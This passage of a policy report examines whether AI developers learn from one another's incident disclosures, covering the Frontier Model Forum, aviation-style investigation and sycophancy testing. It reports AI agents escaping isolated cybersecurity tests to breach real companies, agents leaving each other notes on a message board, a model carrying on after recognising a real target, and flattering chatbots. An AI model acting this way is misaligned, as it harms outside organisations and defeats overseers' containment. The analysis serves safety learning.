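- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, which includes designing tests, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and making model development safer. This somewhat weakens the trade-secret objection, because a company can reveal a weakness without giving its rivals permission to use the information to improve their products. The limit may be hard to enforce, however, because engineers will still remember the information when they work on those products.

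Little is known about how the companies use the agreement. The Forum helped Anthropic and OpenAI brief researchers at other companies on jailbreaks and on misuse of their products. In February 2026 it announced that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and in May it claimed that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It did not describe any of the improvements or say how many exchanges there had been. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how exactly the agreement is implemented and used. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public.

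The same commenter thought companies might still share privately what they will not publish, because legal and communications departments worry less about a message to other laboratories. This seems right when the concern is embarrassment or jailbreaks, but less clearly so when it is lawsuits. A plaintiff could demand a document the company had sent to five competitors, and the company's lawyers would have trouble claiming it was still confidential legal advice.

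The agreement's scope is a bigger problem for the failures considered here. The Forum wrote that the agreement is narrowly scoped to manage major risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons and advanced hacking. One category covers flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which could include a reward that makes a chatbot flatter people. OpenAI could perhaps have used the agreement to share the reward weights behind the GPT-4o update, but nothing suggests that it did, or that anyone at the Forum would have expected it to.

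The Hugging Face intrusion fits much better. The Forum argues that near misses and other early warnings belong in voluntary channels, not in formal government reports. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 was such a warning. If OpenAI had described it to the other members, they could have searched their own systems for agents leaving each other notes. There is no public sign that it did. OpenAI's leaders may not have understood the message board's importance in time to share anything, and no agreement between companies can fix that.

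Competition law also makes private sharing harder. Rivals who exchange information in secret can be suspected of coordinating on prices or products, which is much less of a problem when they publish it. The Forum says its procedures ensure that members comply with antitrust law. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that in September 2026, when the three companies were discussing safety together, Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for such talks, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said no waiver was needed. If these two companies disagree about the legal risk, a cautious lawyer may well advise sharing less.

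The arrangement also excludes some of the companies with the most to learn or teach. xAI, which had two public failures with its prompts in two months, is not a member, and neither is Hugging Face. Chinese developers, small companies and university researchers are also outside it. The Forum wants to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, which would help xAI sooner than a small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model.

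Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Such a body could require members to share the causes of failures, which the Forum's voluntary agreement does not do, but it is not yet known whether this one will have that power.

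### What aviation does differently

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates and publishes a report on the probable cause. This report is the main public account of the cause, rather than anything written by the airline or the manufacturer. Engineers from the companies usually take part in the investigation because they know the aircraft, but the Board does not let lawyers or insurers represent the companies in it.

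Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1154) bars lawyers from using any part of the Board's report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. An engineer can therefore help the Board find the cause without worrying that a victim's lawyer will read its conclusion to a jury. The Board's regulations do let lawyers use its separate factual reports, and victims can still sue and prove the cause with their own experts.

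A similar rule for AI would only partly reduce the fear of lawsuits. It would protect a public investigator's report but not a company's own postmortem. The aviation rule is also worded to apply to suits for damages. Bonta is asking for civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices, so an exact copy would probably not have kept an investigator's findings out of his case.

An investigator could help more with trade secrets. The Board can disclose them when it needs to protect health and safety. It must notify the company first, but the company does not have the final say. OpenAI had the final say in the Hugging Face case because it could remove any non-public information from the outside investigation. METR's proposal for independent investigations would give outsiders better access but not, by itself, a legal right to publish.

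An investigator of AI failures would still have good reason to withhold some details, because describing a weakness in a model may help somebody exploit it. Describing a worn helicopter part carries no such risk. Legal powers also wouldn't make the cause of a training fault easier to find. Aviation investigators can examine wreckage and read flight recorders, while somebody investigating GPT-4o's flattery would have needed OpenAI's data and many new training runs. A law would therefore have to require companies to preserve the data and run the experiments for the investigator.

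## Did competitors use what was published?

The case for fuller postmortems rests on an argument with three premises:

1. AI developers depend on one another's public accounts to learn from failures.
2. Those accounts usually leave out causal detail.
3. A developer needs the missing detail to prevent the same failure.

If all three are true, thin disclosure limits how much developers learn from one another.

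The accounts by Google, OpenAI and xAI are good evidence for the premise that detail is missing, although Anthropic's posts on coding faults show that companies can supply it. The other two premises concern what happens inside the companies that read an account, and outsiders can see very little of that. The argument also assumes that a company would act on the detail if it had it.

Three cases offer some evidence: the searches that followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, the spread of sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o update, and xAI's repeated trouble with its own prompts.

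### The search that OpenAI's disclosure prompted

Anthropic provides the clearest example of one developer using another's account. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the search.

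Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. On July 27 it informed Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was involved, and contacted the organisations. It published its account on July 30 and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

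Six of the 141,006 test runs searched had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Somebody who read 1,000 transcripts picked at random would have had only about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had previously noticed the open connection, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not detected anything either. Without a reason to look, Anthropic might well have missed the breaches for months. Even a targeted search may not have found everything, since Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

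OpenAI had published fairly little by the time Anthropic began searching. Its first statement did not cover the models' training, the exact instructions they had received or the warnings that staff had missed. OpenAI did not name the software whose flaw had let the models out until July 28, four days after Anthropic had found its three incidents. OpenAI's models had exploited that flaw to get online, while Anthropic's had found the connection open. Anthropic found a fault that OpenAI had not described because it searched for internet access from a closed test, not for OpenAI's particular cause.

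This counts against the claim that a developer needs causal detail, at least to discover a failure. The most useful fact in OpenAI's statement was probably that the attacking agents came from an AI company's own tests. Hugging Face had described the attack five days earlier but could not identify the source, and there is no public sign that Hugging Face's account led Anthropic to examine anything.

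Preventing a similar failure can require more detail. Another company that used the same software as OpenAI could not check for the flaw until it knew which software was affected. OpenAI had a decent reason to wait before naming the software, because the maker was still working on a repair.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shows that a warning may achieve little on its own. On July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the institute began cybersecurity tests in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute found 19 events in which agents exceeded what it had authorised, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Staff noticed the problem on July 28 and contained it within about an hour.

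The institute thought one possible cause was that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do online. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its own tests, in which the instructions set no limits on where Claude could look. It published that lesson on July 30, five days too late to help the institute. A short account published quickly can therefore be more useful than a thorough one published a month later.

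### One contractor and four companies

By the middle of September, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all confirmed breaches much like Anthropic's. Each could have searched its records after reading about the Hugging Face intrusion, but their statements describe a different sequence of events.

OpenAI learned from Irregular on July 29 that its models had reached the internet and broken into a real website during a test Irregular was running. OpenAI published this on August 4. The next day, Meta confirmed that its model had breached another company, which Mann had already reported for The Information in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta said that it too had heard from Irregular, and promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts. It does not seem to have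 published one. In NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as "very brief and vague".

Google took much longer. Irregular informed it at the end of July about three breaches in May, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google told the affected companies but did not announce the breaches, because it thought the models had done no damage and it therefore had nothing it needed to disclose. It confirmed the breaches on September 18, about seven weeks after hearing of them, and only because The Wall Street Journal had found out.

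| Company | How it learned | When it confirmed publicly | What it explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, prompted by OpenAI | July 30 | The number of runs, the sequence of events, how each model reacted, which checks were missing and what would change |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 | An open connection, a fictional target that shared its name with a real site, and a promise to review outside testing |
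| Meta | Irregular told it | August 5 | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | September 18 | Gemini took real sites for part of the test, and stopped |

Of the four, only Anthropic explained in any detail why its checks had failed. It listed measures that could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely, including confirming before each test that every route to the internet was closed and monitoring the logs during the test. It also disclosed that an older model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that a target was real and carried on. But it also competed with OpenAI, ending its post with a list of ways its own incidents differed from the Hugging Face intrusion.

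Google's silence hurt competitors less than it might have, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the contractor's fault. But the lack of damage was a poor reason to stay silent, because a harmless breach lets companies learn from a fault without anyone being hurt.

Together, the statements suggest that OpenAI's disclosure probably led to all of these discoveries, though mostly indirectly. Anthropic read it, searched its own tests and contacted Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes how the contractor then disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs after working with one of its customers. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified the relevant companies in late July. OpenAI therefore learned of one of its own breaches because a competitor had acted on OpenAI's account of another.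 But only Anthropic is known to have learned from a public account. OpenAI, Meta and Google learned from a private message, which weakens the claim that developers depend on what others publish.

The contractor also helps to explain why four competitors had breaches within a few months of one another. All four had bought tests from Irregular, and their breaches were largely the result of one shared fault. The cluster therefore does not show that the companies fail to learn from one another. Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April and Google's from May, so neither company could have prevented these by reading what OpenAI published in July.

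Irregular took that argument too far. It traced the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic reported that its three incidents each occurred in a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several events with the same root cause are still separate incidents.

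The exact shared cause is also unclear. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left a connection open. A source told Sabin that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on how to run tests that typically did allow internet access. The difference matters for prevention because an engineer can correct a wrong setting by checking it, but a disagreement about what the setting should be will return unless both sides write down what they expect.

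Irregular disclosed some useful facts. The breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so reviewers should read the late stages of long runs. But Irregular did not say how many incidents there were or when it made its repairs, and Woodward complained that an outside reader could not test any of its claims.

Irregular's candor is also a problem. In early August, it declined to say whether the fault had affected other customers, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Later that month, it wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". But Google, which Irregular had notified in July, had not yet commented publicly and did not for at least another three weeks.

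Irregular's involvement accounts for the later breaches but cannot explain the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted Anthropic's search. The Irish Times lists that intrusion among the breaches in which Irregular was involved, but OpenAI had described the Hugging Face tests as internal and wrote that its Irregular case was separate.

Rising capability may also have played a part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks whether the leading developers have crossed a shared capability threshold. An open connection does little harm while models cannot exploit what they find. Several companies' models could become able to do so at about the same time, whatever any of the companies publishes. This explanation fits Irregular's own account that the real website was easy for most of the leading models to break into.

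Finally, a company's reason for searching for a problem can differ from its reason for publishing what it finds. Anthropic searched because of OpenAI, but Meta and Google confirmed their breaches after journalists had found them. Politicians added to the pressure, as when Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations in an August letter to Meta. Announcements are therefore poor evidence of how many companies looked for a problem because a competitor had described it.

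### Sycophancy tests after May 2025

A lesson from OpenAI's May 2025 post on the flattering GPT-4o update was to test for sycophancy before a release and stop the launch if the results were bad. Other developers published sycophancy results over the following months, but it is hard to show that they got the idea from OpenAI.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22, less than three weeks after OpenAI's post. Their system card lists sycophancy towards users among the problems testers looked for. Anthropic had little need of OpenAI's post to think of this, since its researchers had published sycophancy tests in 2022 and the paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* in 2023.

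In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested for sycophancy and found it to some degree in every model it tested from both companies except OpenAI's o3. Its own Claude Opus 4, released after Anthropic had been testing for sycophancy for years, was among the models that sometimes ended up encouraging simulated users who seemed delusional. OpenAI tested Claude on other subjects, including jailbreaks and hallucination, so if either company learned about sycophancy testing from the exchange, it was more likely OpenAI.

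xAI reported a sycophancy rate of 7 percent in its model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, using a test from Anthropic's 2023 research. Its card for Grok 4.1, three months later, gave 19 percent when the model reasoned before answering and 23 percent when it did not. xAI released the model anyway. It may have thought the increase acceptable, but it apparently did not treat the result as a reason to stop a launch, which was the more demanding half of OpenAI's lesson. When Google announced Gemini 3 that November, it claimed reduced sycophancy but gave no figure in the announcement.

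None of these companies seems to have credited OpenAI's post. They may still have used it, since a company has little to gain from crediting a competitor in its own safety documents. But a test that appeared after the post could also have come from older research, users' screenshots of ChatGPT or the public criticism that followed. Anthropic's search in July 2026 is much better evidence of influence because the company named OpenAI's disclosure as the reason and began within two days.

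When a company doesn't credit its sources, the best sign of influence would be a change that only a reader of the post was likely to make. For example, OpenAI disclosed that several changes that had each looked harmless had together weakened its primary reward signal. If another developer had announced soon afterwards that it now checked how combined changes affected the influence of its older rewards, OpenAI's post would have been the likely source. No developer is known to have announced this, though a company could easily make such a change without telling anyone.

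### Why xAI's own knowledge did not protect it

A company that suffers a failure knows the causal details that its competitors lack, but those details are not always enough to prevent a similar failure. After the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, xAI knew the edit's wording, who had made it and how that person had avoided review, yet it had another failure involving the prompt less than eight weeks later.

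One reply is that these were different faults. In May, an employee got around a review and changed Grok's prompt. In July, a software update added text to it. xAI's engineers could have known everything about the May incident and still not known that obsolete code contained instructions for Grok. On this view, the two cases are not evidence for or against the value of detailed disclosure.

The reply is partly right, but both faults let unapproved text reach the model. Regularly comparing the complete prompt with an approved version could have caught both. xAI could have drawn that broader lesson in May, although the similarity is easier to see after the second failure, and eight weeks is not long to rebuild a system.

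The reply is weaker for two earlier failures at xAI, the unapproved prompt edits of February and May 2025. The second was the same kind of fault as the first, and xAI knew exactly what had gone wrong the first time. It may have introduced its review process between the two, since it said that the person who made the May edit had circumvented one. If so, xAI had learned from the first failure but applied the lesson badly.

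OpenAI had a similar experience in July 2026, when its agents rebuilt a message board that some of its staff already knew about.

This evidence weakens the case that fuller postmortems would prevent many failures. If companies often fail despite complete knowledge of the causes, a competitor with a good summary is unlikely to do better. Developers may still need causal detail, even if it isn't enough to prevent failure.

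### Other things that limit learning

A company may understand a risk and accept it because the product sells. A developer who reads the Meta researchers' paper on heart emojis learns how to avoid making a chatbot less helpful, but also how to make it more popular. Publishing more detail will not change the decision of a company that cares more about popularity than helpfulness.

Checking for known failures also takes time, which costs money. Irregular usually had only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests involving at least thousands of simulations. Even if its engineers had known about every previous containment failure, they might still have lacked the time to check each route to the internet.

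In other cases, competitors' technology differs too much for them to use what was published. Anthropic explained its compiler bug in depth, for example, but few other companies could use the repair.

Developers may also already know the mechanism behind a failure. Researchers had linked user approval to sycophancy well before April 2025, and Google's competitors probably recognised the technique behind Gemini's pictures. A postmortem then mainly shows that a known risk has caused a failure at a large company. That can still help an engineer who has been asking for a sycophancy test, because she can show her manager what happened to OpenAI. A single page may serve that purpose as well as a long report.

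Nearly all of these explanations are compatible with one another. Suppose that a developer avoids a competitor's failure only if it learns the cause, can apply that knowledge to its own system and is willing to pay for the repair. In an invented example, these steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, each given that the previous steps succeeded. The developer then avoids the failure 6 percent of the time. Doubling the first probability by publishing better accounts would raise the total to 12 percent, and so would doubling the last by giving companies a stronger reason to act. An outsider who knew only the 6 percent figure could not tell which step was holding developers back.

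### What record could settle the question

To separate these explanations, somebody would need to follow each published account into the companies that read it. For every other developer, the record would have to show:

- whether its product had a similar weakness when the account appeared
- what its engineers already knew about the cause
- what it changed afterwards, when, and which source prompted the change
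- whether the same fault later reached users, or tests caught it first

The last item matters because outsiders can almost never see when a company has learned from another's failure. A company that reads a postmortem, finds the same mistake in its own code and fixes it before anybody notices has no reason to announce it. Repeated failures make the news, so public cases will tend to make competitors look worse at learning than they are.

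Existing incident registers were not built to track whether companies use what their competitors publish. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) contains a short AI-generated summary of the event and the company's response, and a reason for classing it as an incident. Researchers could use such entries to count breaches, but not to learn whether OpenAI's disclosure had helped Anthropic find the breaches.

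SANS Institute describes a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange that would come closer to answering this question. This independent organisation would confidentially collect reports of incidents and near misses from developers, infrastructure providers and others, and turn recurring failures into shared controls. If members also reported what they had changed in response to each finding, researchers could compare responses to detailed and vague findings, and see how often members already knew the cause.

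The comparison would need far more cases than are now public. If competitors repeated 40 percent of the failures described in thin accounts and 20 percent of those described in detailed ones (again, invented numbers), researchers would need about 80 accounts of each kind to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting even that large a difference by the usual statistical standard. This report compares about a dozen public accounts from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

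More cases alone would not show whether better accounts help competitors avoid failures, because companies tend to give more detail about faults in code than about faults in training. If competitors repeated fewer of the failures described in detail, this could be because code faults are easier to avoid rather than because the accounts were better. Researchers would have to compare accounts of similar faults, which would leave even fewer cases.

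An experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could plant a known fault in several copies of a small AI product and ask engineers to find it. One group would get a vague account of the same fault at another company, a second would get a detailed account, and a third would get none. If the engineers with the detailed account found the fault much more often than those with the vague one, that would show that the added detail helps. The experiment would not show whether companies would give their engineers time to look for such faults.
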